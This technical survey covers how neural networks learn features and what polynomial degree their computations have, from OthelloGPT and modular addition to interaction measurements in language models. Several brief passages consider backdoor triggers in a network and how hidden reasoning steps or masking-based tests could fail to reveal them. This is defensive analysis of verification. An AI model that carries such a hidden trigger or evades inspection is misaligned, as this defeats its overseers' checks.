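Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 grid. A new disc changes the colour of any unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves. Its raw inputs are the moves played so far, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. The training data contain neither the board nor the rules.

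Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network represents the board anyway. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), their nonlinear probes, which were small networks themselves, misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the probes were applied to an untrained network. Linear probes, which can use only weighted sums of the activity, did little better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

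Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can recover the board when discs are labeled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the two labelings again on the same network. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers for the first study and the accuracy at a selected layer for the second.

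| Probe | Description of each square | Accuracy in 2023 | Accuracy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Nonlinear | Mine, yours or empty | Not given | 98.5% |

The two descriptions differ by a factor of ±1 that depends on whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and -1 if it is white. Let s be +1 if black is about to move and -1 if white is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and -1 for "yours". Then m = cs, so c = ms. If the network stores m and s as separate features, m has degree 1 over them and c has degree 2.

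A linear probe can't multiply m by s, but it can detect empty squares. On average over a full game, 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc. A probe that detected every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 73% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the linear probes for colour.

The multiplication is necessary only because one probe has to work for the whole game. Nanda and colleagues treat black as the player to move at every odd-numbered move and white at every even-numbered one, so s is fixed at any single move and colour equals either m or −m. A linear probe trained only on odd-numbered moves could therefore read the colours.

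A linear probe computes a weighted sum for each possible answer and chooses the largest, so its accuracy is evidence of low order in Minsky and Papert's sense, which doesn't imply low Fourier degree.

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. To check this, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity to flip a disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activity unchanged. The later layers therefore use this feature.

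The relative description lowers the degree of the check for a legal capture. In the simplest case, a player moves to an empty square next to an opposing disc, with one of the player's discs just beyond it. With yes-or-no features for "mine", "yours" and "empty", the check is a product of three features. With features for black, white and empty, the check also depends on whose turn it is, so it needs two products of four features, one for each player. For a line of any length, the relative description lowers the degree by one and halves the number of products. The full test for a legal move combines lines in up to eight directions, so its degree is higher in both descriptions.

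*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later studies, which describe the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. These two steps match the division into a feature map and a head. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it identifies the complete board. Some of its predictions must therefore use other features, and a bound on the degree of the head that reads the board wouldn't cover those predictions.

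### Sines and cosines in modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as a clock does with p = 12. Its degree over bits can be as high as the number of input bits, which is the maximum. If p = 128, each number has seven bits, and the top bit of the answer has degree 14. This happens because each carry is the majority of two input bits and the previous carry, and one term of the majority function multiplies all three, so each position adds two bits to the largest term.

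Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, describe how several groups found in 2023 that small transformers trained on this task place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation. Each number a has the features cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. The features of the sum then follow from two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)

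sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each product is one feature of a times one feature of b, so both expressions have degree 2. The network can score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b - c)). This is a weighted sum of the two expressions, with weights cos(wc) and sin(wc), so it also has degree 2. The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

One of the 2023 studies used p = 113. For that p, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998 when k = 1. Adding the scores for several values of k widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. If the network used every k from 1 to 56, the correct answer would score 56 and every wrong answer would score -1/2. The exact test for each answer therefore also has degree 2 over these features.

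If we start from tokens instead of bits, the answer depends on only two inputs, so its interaction order is already 2, and so is its degree over a one-hot code. Periodic features can't lower this degree, but they reduce the number of products. The one-hot code needs 113 products for each possible answer, or 12,769 in all. Periodic features need four products for each value of k, which can be reused for every answer, so five values of k need only 20.

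### Periodic number features in language models

Language models also learn periodic features from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for Meta's Llama 3 models. They used a Fourier transform along the number line, which breaks the embeddings into waves that repeat every T numbers rather than into parity functions. Every model they examined, from old word embeddings to DeepSeek-V3, had strong waves at T = 2, 5 and 10.

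A spike at period T doesn't guarantee that later layers can easily extract a number's remainder after division by T. Fu and colleagues tested this with linear probes, scored so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In a transformer with 300 million parameters, the probes scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, had a larger spike at period 10, but its probes scored about 0. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes.

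They also prove that a linear probe can't beat chance without some power at period T or its harmonics, but that no amount of power guarantees success. In their construction, a number n = r + mT, with remainder r modulo T, has the embedding Ar + Bm. Increasing A strengthens the periodic signal, while increasing B spreads out numbers with the same remainder until they overlap with numbers that have other remainders.

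With A = 1 and B = T, the embedding is the number n itself. For T = 2, a polynomial in n that is positive on even numbers and negative on odd ones has to change sign 999 times between 0 and 999, so its degree must be at least 999. The same test has degree 1 over a feature that holds the remainder of n divided by 2.

To find out where the readable features come from, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of its training text.

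| Training text | Probe score for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |

The spikes were nearly the same in every version, because they depend only on how often each number occurs. The readable features also depend on which words and other numbers appear nearby. Even with the original text, the probes stayed near chance for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have little to do with decimal notation.

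Networks trained only on addition learned different features depending on how the tokenizer split the numbers. In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, each token holds up to three digits, so the network must compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, including any carry. Probes could then read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the network almost perfectly. When both numbers and their sum fitted in single tokens, the task involved no remainders, and the probes stayed near chance. In base 15, the probes could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

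*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) looks for such features in three pretrained models that add numbers below 100 with 77% to 98% accuracy. It describes their number representations as a helix, which combines periodic features with a linear one. The sum has degree 1 in the linear feature, and the periodic features give its last digit by the same identities as in modular addition.

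*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama on questions about concepts that repeat in cycles, such as months. Probes trained only on addition found features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these features also steered the model's answers to the cyclic questions, so the model uses them there. A feature with period 12 would reduce arithmetic with months to degree 2, but Llama relies on base-10 addition instead. So we can't assume a model has learned the features that give each task its lowest degree.

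### Why many tasks favour shared features

If a network learns the computation with the lowest realization degree (the sum of the degrees of its stages), the theorems of Zhang and colleagues help explain when it should learn shared features. Features never lower this total for a single task, so a network that only had to predict whether one particular Othello square was a legal move would gain nothing by representing the board.

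When several tasks share features, computing those features adds at most d² to the total degree, where d is the number of hidden bits. Sharing therefore reduces the total degree by at least the sum of the tasks' conditional degrees (how much the features lower the degree of each task) minus d². With 10 hidden bits, computing the features adds at most 100. If the features lower the degree of every task by 2, sharing them is certain to reduce the total degree once there are more than 50 tasks. OthelloGPT predicts whether each of 60 possible moves is legal, and all of these predictions can use the same board.

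The theorem that identifies the hidden bits as the best features, up to order and sign, depends on how we generate the tasks. For each task, we choose k from 1 to d, with a fixed positive probability for each value, and then draw a function uniformly from all functions of degree at most k over the hidden bits. The result holds in the limit of many tasks.

The earlier two-bit example shows why. The 16 functions with outputs +1 or -1 have an average degree of 1.5 over both the bits x1 and x2 and the features y1 = x1 and y2 = x1x2. The six functions of degree at most 1 over the bits have an average degree of 0.67 over the bits and 1 over the features. If one task in ten comes from these six and the rest from all 16, the average is about 1.42 over the bits and 1.45 over the features. This small advantage of the bits adds up over tasks, while the network computes its features only once, so the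 advantage eventually outweighs any difference in the computation needed to produce the features.

"Hidden bits" here means the variables over which tasks tend to have low degree, which may not be the ones a person would choose. In Othello, if you know the side to move, labelling pieces by colour gives the same information as labelling them "mine" or "yours". Legal captures have a lower degree with the "mine" or "yours" labels, so the theorem's reasoning favours the features that Nanda and colleagues found.

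However, Othello doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a reversible relationship between the raw inputs and the hidden bits, but different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. It also requires every combination of hidden bits to occur, and some arrangements of discs can't occur in any game. Finally, it assumes that the network has exactly d binary features, solves every task perfectly and finds the lowest possible realization degree.

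Zhang and colleagues don't prove that training achieves this minimum. They rely on earlier evidence that many kinds of neural networks are biased toward low-degree functions of bits. Their theorem also requires some tasks that output a hidden bit, although they conjecture that this is often unnecessary. Because the theorem covers randomly drawn tasks, it doesn't rule out an extra feature for a trigger that an attacker trains into the network.

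### Learning polynomials in stages

The theorems on shared features compare finished computations and don't cover how many examples a network needs to learn those features. To study that, we can use the theory of hierarchical polynomials, which are functions of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d variables and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. Such a function usually has degree kq over x, but only degree q over the feature p(x).

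*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang and Nichani, 2023) proves that a three-layer network can learn many such functions from about d^k examples. Kernel methods, which learn only the weights on features fixed in advance, need about d^(kq). With d = 100, k = 2 and q = 3, the network needs about 10,000 examples and kernel methods need about 10^12, ignoring constant factors.

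Most of this difference comes from the number of coefficients to fit. A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, while one of degree 6 has about 1.7 billion. Once the network has learned p, it only has to fit the four coefficients of g. A method with fixed features can't learn p as a feature, so it has to fit the degree-6 polynomial directly.

Earlier results mostly concerned linear features, which are weighted sums of the inputs. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) reviews these results. The number of examples they require grows as a power of d that doesn't depend on the degree of g. For a single quadratic feature, a 2023 result by Nichani and colleagues required about d⁴ examples. Wang and Nichani lowered this to about d², which is the best possible. The 2024 paper then studied functions that combine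 several nonlinear features.

Wang and Nichani assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that training adjusts one layer at a time. Learning in stages also depends on the final answers indicating which features are useful, and parity's answers don't. If we split 16 bits into four blocks, the parity of each block is uncorrelated with the parity of all 16. Training that relies on correlation with the answer therefore can't find the block parities.

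### Parity with written steps

One way to provide this missing information is to train a language model to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each step becomes a token that later steps can read. For the parity of n bits, the steps are

y2 = x1x2, y3 = y2x3, and so on up to yn = y(n-1)xn.

This takes n - 1 steps, each of degree 2 over the two values it reads. Each step produces a running product, which the next step reads. The final answer still has degree n over the original bits, because each step adds only one new bit.

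*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the harder problem of learning the parity of an unknown set of k out of d bits. Its method multiplies the k bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, which also takes k - 1 products.

Without these steps, training gets almost no information about which bits to use. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, and the parity functions for any two choices are uncorrelated. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is so similar for all of them that even a tiny error in it can hide the difference. Kim and Suzuki prove limits of this kind for methods that see only an approximate gradient averaged over the examples. These limits don't apply to a method that solves linear equations.

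A single update is provably enough if training supplies the correct intermediate products and uses slightly more than d² examples. If a step multiplies two bits, the product of its result and those two bits is always +1. The product of its result and any other pair of bits averages close to zero. With 100,000 examples, that average would typically be about 0.003 in size, so the correct pair is easy to identify.

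When a network has to generate its own steps during training, log₂ k updates are enough, one for each level of products, provided the network ignores steps that depend on earlier ones it hasn't learned.

However, Kim and Suzuki build the multiplication into their network. Its attention layer averages the values it selects, and a fixed function converts the average of two bits into their product. The network only has to learn which positions to read. Their theorems therefore explain how written steps help it find the right inputs, but not how it could learn to multiply them.

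The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits. With k = 32, a network trained only on the final answers learned nothing useful, and adding more layers didn't help. Networks trained with correct intermediate products, or with a check on their own steps, solved the problem. A network trained on the steps without either aid improved at the intermediate products, but its final answers were never better than chance. Parity is very sensitive to such errors. If each of the 31 products were independently wrong 10% of the time, the final answer would be right only 50.05% of the time.

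*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which revealing one intermediate result reduces a parity of degree 3 to one of degree 2. It cites a conjecture that learning the parity of k out of d bits takes at least about d^(k/2) examples when k is at least 2. For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, reducing the degree from 3 to 2 would lower this minimum from 1,000 examples to 100.

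It also helps if the steps always come in the same order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers to find the parity of up to 90 out of 100 bits. The number of examples they needed hardly depended on the number of bits in the parity when the order was fixed, but grew roughly in proportion to it when the order varied randomly between examples. Every order uses products of degree 2, so the degree of the steps doesn't fully determine how hard they are to learn.

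A network can also reuse the steps for parities it hasn't seen. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) trained transformers on written steps for different choices of the secret bits. The transformers could handle new choices after training on a number of them roughly proportional to d, which is a small fraction of all possible choices when k is large.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, bound the error for parity with and without written steps. Their bound grows linearly with input length when the model writes each step, and exponentially when it doesn't. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that computing parity directly must produce a large error. They also apply to an idealised learner, whose solution has smaller weights and is less sensitive to changes in them than one Lintilhac and Shaikh construct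 by hand.

Lintilhac and Shaikh compared this construction with small transformers trained on functions whose terms all had the same degree, from 1 to 5. The trained networks had smaller weights and less sensitivity, by a factor of about 100. The gap between their training and test errors grew faster than linearly with the degree. Lintilhac and Shaikh couldn't get networks to converge above degree 5, so these experiments don't test the predictions for long parities.

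### Steps inside the network

A network can compute intermediate results with or without writing them as text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compared both approaches on parity. Models trained to write their steps were always correct for inputs of 8 to 256 bits, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers erased the steps before the final answer, so they relied on the written text. Networks that wrote nothing also solved parity in 15 of 18 training runs when the training supplied the correct running result at every position. Both kinds of network learned the intermediate features from correct values given during training.

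*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can move the reasoning steps from the text into the network's layers. The training has log k stages and the network has log k layers, so for a parity of k = 32 bits, five layers of pairwise products are enough. The number of examples needed grows only as a power of the input length, as it does with written steps.

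*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) studies a third possibility, in which the network passes lists of numbers to itself instead of words. Training starts with the parity of a few bits and adds more bits in later phases, so each new list can build on the previous one. This worked much better than starting with easier examples. The theoretical analysis assumes that each list already matches the parity of the earlier bits perfectly.

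These three methods differ in how easily a verifier can inspect the steps. Suppose a model detects a 30-bit trigger in 29 steps of degree 2, using AND instead of multiplication. If it writes every step and its answer depends on what it writes, a verifier can read the text and check each result against its two inputs. If the steps are in hidden layers or lists of numbers, the verifier first has to find the features that hold the results and work out what they mean.

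## What degrees have been measured in language models?

Researchers have estimated how much of the variation in a large language model's output comes from low-degree terms. The estimates depend on whether they vary words or sentences, embeddings, attention heads, or features from a dictionary. Nobody has measured a large language model's exact degree, and testing alone couldn't establish it, because one rare exception to a low-degree pattern can raise the degree to the number of input variables.

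### Masking words and sentences

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studies one text at a time. It splits the text into n units, such as words, and replaces some of them with a placeholder token. Each unit is either present or masked, so the model's output is a function of n bits and has an ordinary Fourier expansion. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns a positive score into a negative one. The effect of "never" depends on whether "fails" is present, so the expansion has a term for the pair.

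This function describes the model's behaviour on one text and its masked versions. If the model has interaction order k over words, the function has degree at most k, because limiting each position to two values can't add interactions. A large term on four words is therefore evidence that the model's interaction order is at least 4. Even if one text has no such terms, other texts may have them.

Kang and colleagues used two models:

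- DistilBERT, a small model tuned to classify movie reviews. The units are words, and the output is the model's score for "positive". They tested 160 reviews of 8 to 2,047 words.
- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on two question-answering datasets with 100 examples each. The units are words in DROP, where questions require counting, adding or sorting, and sentences in HotpotQA, where they require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The output measures how probable the model's original answer remains when parts of the text are missing.

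For short texts, they could fit every term up to a given size by regression. They measured each fit's faithfulness, the share of the output's variance over random masks that the fit predicts. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| Text | Degree 1 | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 | Up to degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
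| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | | |

Blank cells mark fits with too many terms to compute. The error of the best fit up to degree k equals the weight above degree k, so each row estimates how the weight, excluding the constant term, is spread across degrees. In the shortest reviews, about 84% of the weight is at degree 1, 12% at degree 2 and 3% at degree 3. In the shortest HotpotQA texts, the shares are 38%, 25%, 14% and 7% for degrees 1 to 4, which leaves about 16% above degree 4.

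Every HotpotQA question can be answered from at most three sentences, but terms that involve at most three sentences explain only 77% of the variance in the model's output, which is a probability score. The number of facts that a task requires therefore doesn't limit the degree of the output, since sentences that aren't needed for the answer can still affect the score.

### Finding interactions in long texts

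Regression on every possible term is impractical for long texts. There are about 8 × 10^12 ways to choose five words out of 1,000. SPEX searches for the large terms in three steps:

1. Run the model on groups of masks whose structure sorts all 2^n Fourier coefficients into 256 bins, where each bin contains the sum of its coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most of the large ones have a bin to themselves.
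2. Repeat this with some units switched, so that masked ones become present and present ones become masked. A term's sign reverses if it contains an odd number of the switched units, so the pattern of reversals identifies the term.
3. Subtract the terms found so far from the bins and search again, because this can leave another large term alone in its bin.

Switching one unit at a time would identify a term of any size, but 1,000 words would take 1,000 switches. SPEX takes its switching patterns from an error-correcting code and needs only 55, but it is limited to smaller terms. Kang and colleagues set the limit at about five units. Their proof holds when the number of units in the term plus the number of misread signs is at most five, so it covers a three-word term with up to two misread signs, but a five-word term only if every sign is read correctly.

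SPEX can't identify a 20-word term with a large coefficient, but such a term would lower the faithfulness of the fit. If a fit of degree at most 5 has a faithfulness of 0.87, terms above degree 5 account for at most 13% of the variance. The next table compares SPEX with a degree-1 fit on longer texts.

| Text | Degree-1 fit | SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 |
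| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

For the longest reviews, at least 71% of the variance comes from terms of about five words or fewer. The other 29% could come from larger terms or from many small effects that SPEX missed. Missed small effects probably account for some of it, because SPEX found an average of 370 terms in the shortest reviews but only 82 in the longest, where single words alone could supply more than 1,000. For DROP, the unexplained share is between a third and a half, so these results are compatible with a good deal of high-degree weight.

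The terms are often easy to interpret. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence term consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another test, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a term combining both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed it towards this answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was wrong about as often, but its terms were different and included one on "you haven't yet", so two models can give the same answer to the same text through different interactions.

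### Few terms, mostly built on smaller ones

SPEX needs up to 43,000 runs of the model for a single long text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets equally faithful fits with about a tenth as many. It masks units at random, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output, and calculates the trees' Fourier expansion exactly. A tree that checks at most d units per input has degree at most d. The paper tries limits of three and five checks as well as no limit, so the method has no fixed cap on degree.

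It has a different weakness. The training procedure adds a check only if that check improves the predictions, so it can miss a five-word term, such as the parity of five words, when no smaller set of those words has any effect. Butler and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial function made of ten such terms.

Their tests used reviews of 256 to 512 words, DROP passages of the same length and HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences. They also tested CLIP, which matches images with captions, using image patches and caption words as units. For the two question-answering datasets, the paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues used.

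For the reviews and the image captions, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the trees' full expansion. A general function of degree 2 on 256 words has 32,897 coefficients, so the expansion is very sparse. But the 200 coefficients reproduce what the trees learned, so they and the full expansion both omit any part of the model's output that the trees missed.

Butler and colleagues also found that when an interaction is large, its subsets usually have large interactions too. They took 20 samples from the review and caption tasks and ran SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest terms, they removed one unit at a time and checked whether the term for the remaining units was also among the largest. On average, more than 80% of these terms were.

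This rate overstates the pattern because it also counts single units. Removing the only unit from a term leaves the constant, so every single unit scores 100% when the constant is on the list, as it nearly always is. If 80 of the 100 largest terms were single units, the rate would be at least 80% even if no interaction came with its subsets. By a second, more convincing measure, nearly all of the largest terms could be built up from the constant by adding one unit at a time, with every intermediate term also on the list.

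Such a hierarchy would rule out the parity of 30 bits but not a 30-bit trigger detector, which has a coefficient of the same size on every subset of its 30 bits.

### How the masks affect the result

The degree depends on which units the researchers mask. A term on three words in the same sentence has degree 3 over words but degree 1 over sentences. Grouping words into sentences can lower the degree but never raise it, since a term on k words involves at most k sentences. The HotpotQA degrees therefore can't be compared directly with those for reviews, and could be much higher over words.

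The weights also depend on the distribution of masks. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on uniformly random masks, which hide each unit with probability 1/2. In a 100-word text, the chance that such a mask hides fewer than 20 words is less than one in a billion, so the weights describe badly damaged texts. A distribution that kept most of the words could give quite different weights, just as biasing the bits changed the weights of the majority function.

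Masking can reveal a trigger only if the text already contains it, because masks can't add words. If a review includes a three-word trigger phrase, one mask in eight leaves the phrase intact, so a fit should detect the interaction easily, but the unmasked review would already have set off the trigger. Even a fit that was almost perfect on average over many texts wouldn't rule out a trigger that hardly ever occurs in them.

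### Adding noise to every input

Haris and colleagues measure how much a model's output changes when noise affects all the inputs at once. Their theorems assume that the inputs X are independent, normally distributed numbers. The noisy copy is

Y = ρX + √(1 - ρ²)Z,

where Z is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between X and Y. The noise stability of f is the average of f(X)f(Y). Terms of degree k contribute their weight multiplied by ρ^k, so high-degree terms lose most of their weight and low-degree terms keep most of it.

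High stability therefore implies spectral concentration. Scale f so that its total weight is 1, and suppose its stability is at least 1 - δ. Let W be the weight at degree T or above. The noise removes at least a fraction 1 - ρ^T of this weight, and the total loss is at most δ, so

W ≤ δ/(1 - ρ^T).

To guarantee that W is at most ε, where ε is larger than δ, we need

T ≥ log(1 - δ/ε)/log ρ.

Both logarithms are negative, so the threshold is positive. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is about 6.6, so at most 2% of the weight is at degree 7 or above.

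The lemma in the paper's main text has a sign error. It uses the logarithm to base 1/ρ, which makes the threshold -6.6 in this example. The lemma would then apply at T = 0 and limit the function's entire weight to 2% of itself, which is impossible. The appendix has the correct formula and its proof.

Haris and colleagues use this approach to bound the weight at degree 15 or above for four models on texts of 256 tokens. They compare this bound with one from average sensitivity, which is the sum over all terms of each term's size times its weight. If the total weight is 1, the weight at degree 15 or above is at most the average sensitivity divided by 15.

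| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |

These numbers suggest strong concentration, but they are hard to interpret. Haris and colleagues call them percentages, so 0.02 could mean 2% or 0.02%. They don't give the value of ρ for the bounds they list or say whether the noise replaced tokens or changed embeddings. A term of degree 15 over tokens combines 15 positions, but one over embeddings could come from just one token, because powers of a single number also count towards the degree.

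The total weight in these bounds includes the constant term, which can hide the part of the output that varies. For example, the function that adds 10 to the parity of 256 bits has weight 100 on the constant and weight 1 on the parity. Less than 1% of its total weight is at degree 15 or above, even though all of its variation is at degree 256. If the numbers in the table are fractions, this function is more concentrated than the stability bounds guarantee for BERT, RoBERTa or Gemma. Faithfulness doesn't have this problem, because it leaves out the constant.

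### Influential tokens

Haris and colleagues measured each token's influence by calculating how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that token's embedding. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, 5 to 10 of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens had the most influence, and every token had some.

They contrast this with a theorem that would allow up to 1,024 such tokens, and conclude that models are simpler than the theorem predicts. The comparison is misleading because the individual influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten inputs with a tenth of the total each. The lower figure is more informative, because if at least five tokens have a tenth each, at least half of the total influence is in ten tokens or fewer.

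The number of influential tokens doesn't determine the degree. A sum of separate contributions from ten tokens has degree 1 over those tokens, while a product of the same contributions has degree 10. This measure of influence is also based on tiny changes to embeddings, so replacing a token that has little influence by this measure could still have a large effect.

Haris and colleagues also measured noise stability during training. A transformer learning the parity of k bits started with high stability, which fell towards ρ^k, the stability of the parity function. Stability also fell in a four-layer language model trained on 1,000 short pieces of Wikipedia text. When they added a reward for stability to the training objective, stability stayed high and the model reached 70% accuracy in about 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. In these small experiments, concentration on low degrees depended on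 the task and the training objective as well as the architecture.

### Attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied their method to a model's attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer to combine information from different positions. Each variable records whether a head is on or off, and the output is the model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers separately, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions.

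In the fitted expansions, interactions made up a much larger share of the weight in the deeper layers, mainly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. These interactions helped predict which heads the model could do without. When Butler and colleagues used the fit to choose which heads to keep, the model did better on the other 111 questions than when they used a degree-1 fit or the best of 5,000 random choices.

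Some of the interactions within layers may come from the method. After switching heads off, Butler and colleagues multiply the layer's combined head output by 32 and divide it by the number of heads still on. Each head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer are on, which creates interactions even if the rest of the network only adds the contributions up. This rescaling is the same at every depth, so it doesn't explain why interactions matter more in later layers.

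The variables in this experiment are switches that turn parts of the network on or off, whereas a degree over features uses the values those parts compute as its variables. An attention head that is always on can still help compute a high-degree function of the text.

### Bilinear layers

For one type of layer, we can determine the degree from the design without any sampling. In a standard feedforward layer, each unit applies a function such as ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the unit has no finite polynomial degree over real-valued inputs. A unit in a bilinear layer instead multiplies two weighted sums:

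(w1x1 + w2x2 + ...)(v1x1 + v2x2 + ...).

When multiplied out, the layer's outputs contain only squares and products of two inputs, so the layer has degree exactly 2 unless all the products have coefficient zero. With 512 inputs, each output has at most 131,328 different squares and products, and we can calculate every coefficient from the weights. The result holds for all inputs, including rare ones, and measurements on random masks or noisy inputs cannot establish this.

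A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of fixed directions and approximates a layer's activity as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of one feature. Substituting this sum into a bilinear layer also gives a polynomial of degree 2 in the feature values, whichever dictionary we use. The approximation leaves an error, which we have to treat as an additional input.

The degree of the whole network can still be high, because each further bilinear layer can double it. In a simplified attention head that uses its raw scores as weights, each term multiplies three numbers from the embeddings but involves only two positions, so the head has degree 3 over embeddings and interaction order 2 over tokens. A standard head divides its weights by a sum over all the positions it attends to, which can make all of those positions interact. Replacing only the feedforward layers with bilinear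 ones therefore doesn't guarantee a low interaction order over tokens.

### Interactions between dictionary features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how dictionary features combine to affect behaviour. Their additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from interactions beyond a chosen order. They prove that if each feature is randomly included or omitted, independently of the others, the residual equals the normalised weight of those interactions. For order 1, it is therefore the share of the weight on non-constant terms that lies above degree 1, where each variable records whether a feature is included.

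In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour tested, the first-order residual was lower for the learned features than for matched rotations of the same activation space, which replace the features with other directions. Behaviour is therefore closer to additive over the learned features than over the rotated directions. But it isn't completely additive, since terms for pairs of features improved the ranking of unseen feature combinations in all 18 cases.

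One test involved steering, or changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its features. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, adding pairwise terms raised the rank fidelity of the predictions from 0.587 to 0.779 and reduced the ordering error from 0.144 to 0.061. Pairs therefore matter a good deal in that setting, but these scores don't measure how much weight remains above degree 2. The theorem also relies on choosing features independently, which can produce combinations that never occur in text, such as a feature for a particular bridge without the more general feature for bridges.

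A dictionary can also include interactions between features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds features together, whereas *PolySAE* (2026) also includes products of two or three features. In one example, the product of a feature for "coffee" and a feature for "star" corresponds to text about Starbucks. The strengths of the learned interactions don't simply follow how often features occur together.

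An ordinary dictionary could instead have a separate feature for Starbucks. A head that responds to Starbucks would then have degree 1 over that dictionary but degree 2 over one with only "coffee" and "star", even though the model is the same.

Two dictionaries that carry the same information can give different interaction orders for the same function. Suppose a head computes x1x2 from two real-valued features. Switching off either feature removes the whole output, so the features interact. If another dictionary instead contains u = (x1 + x2)/2 and v = (x1 - x2)/2, the same output is u² - v², and switching off u has the same effect whatever the value of v. The interaction order is therefore 1 instead of 2, although the polynomial degree is still 2.

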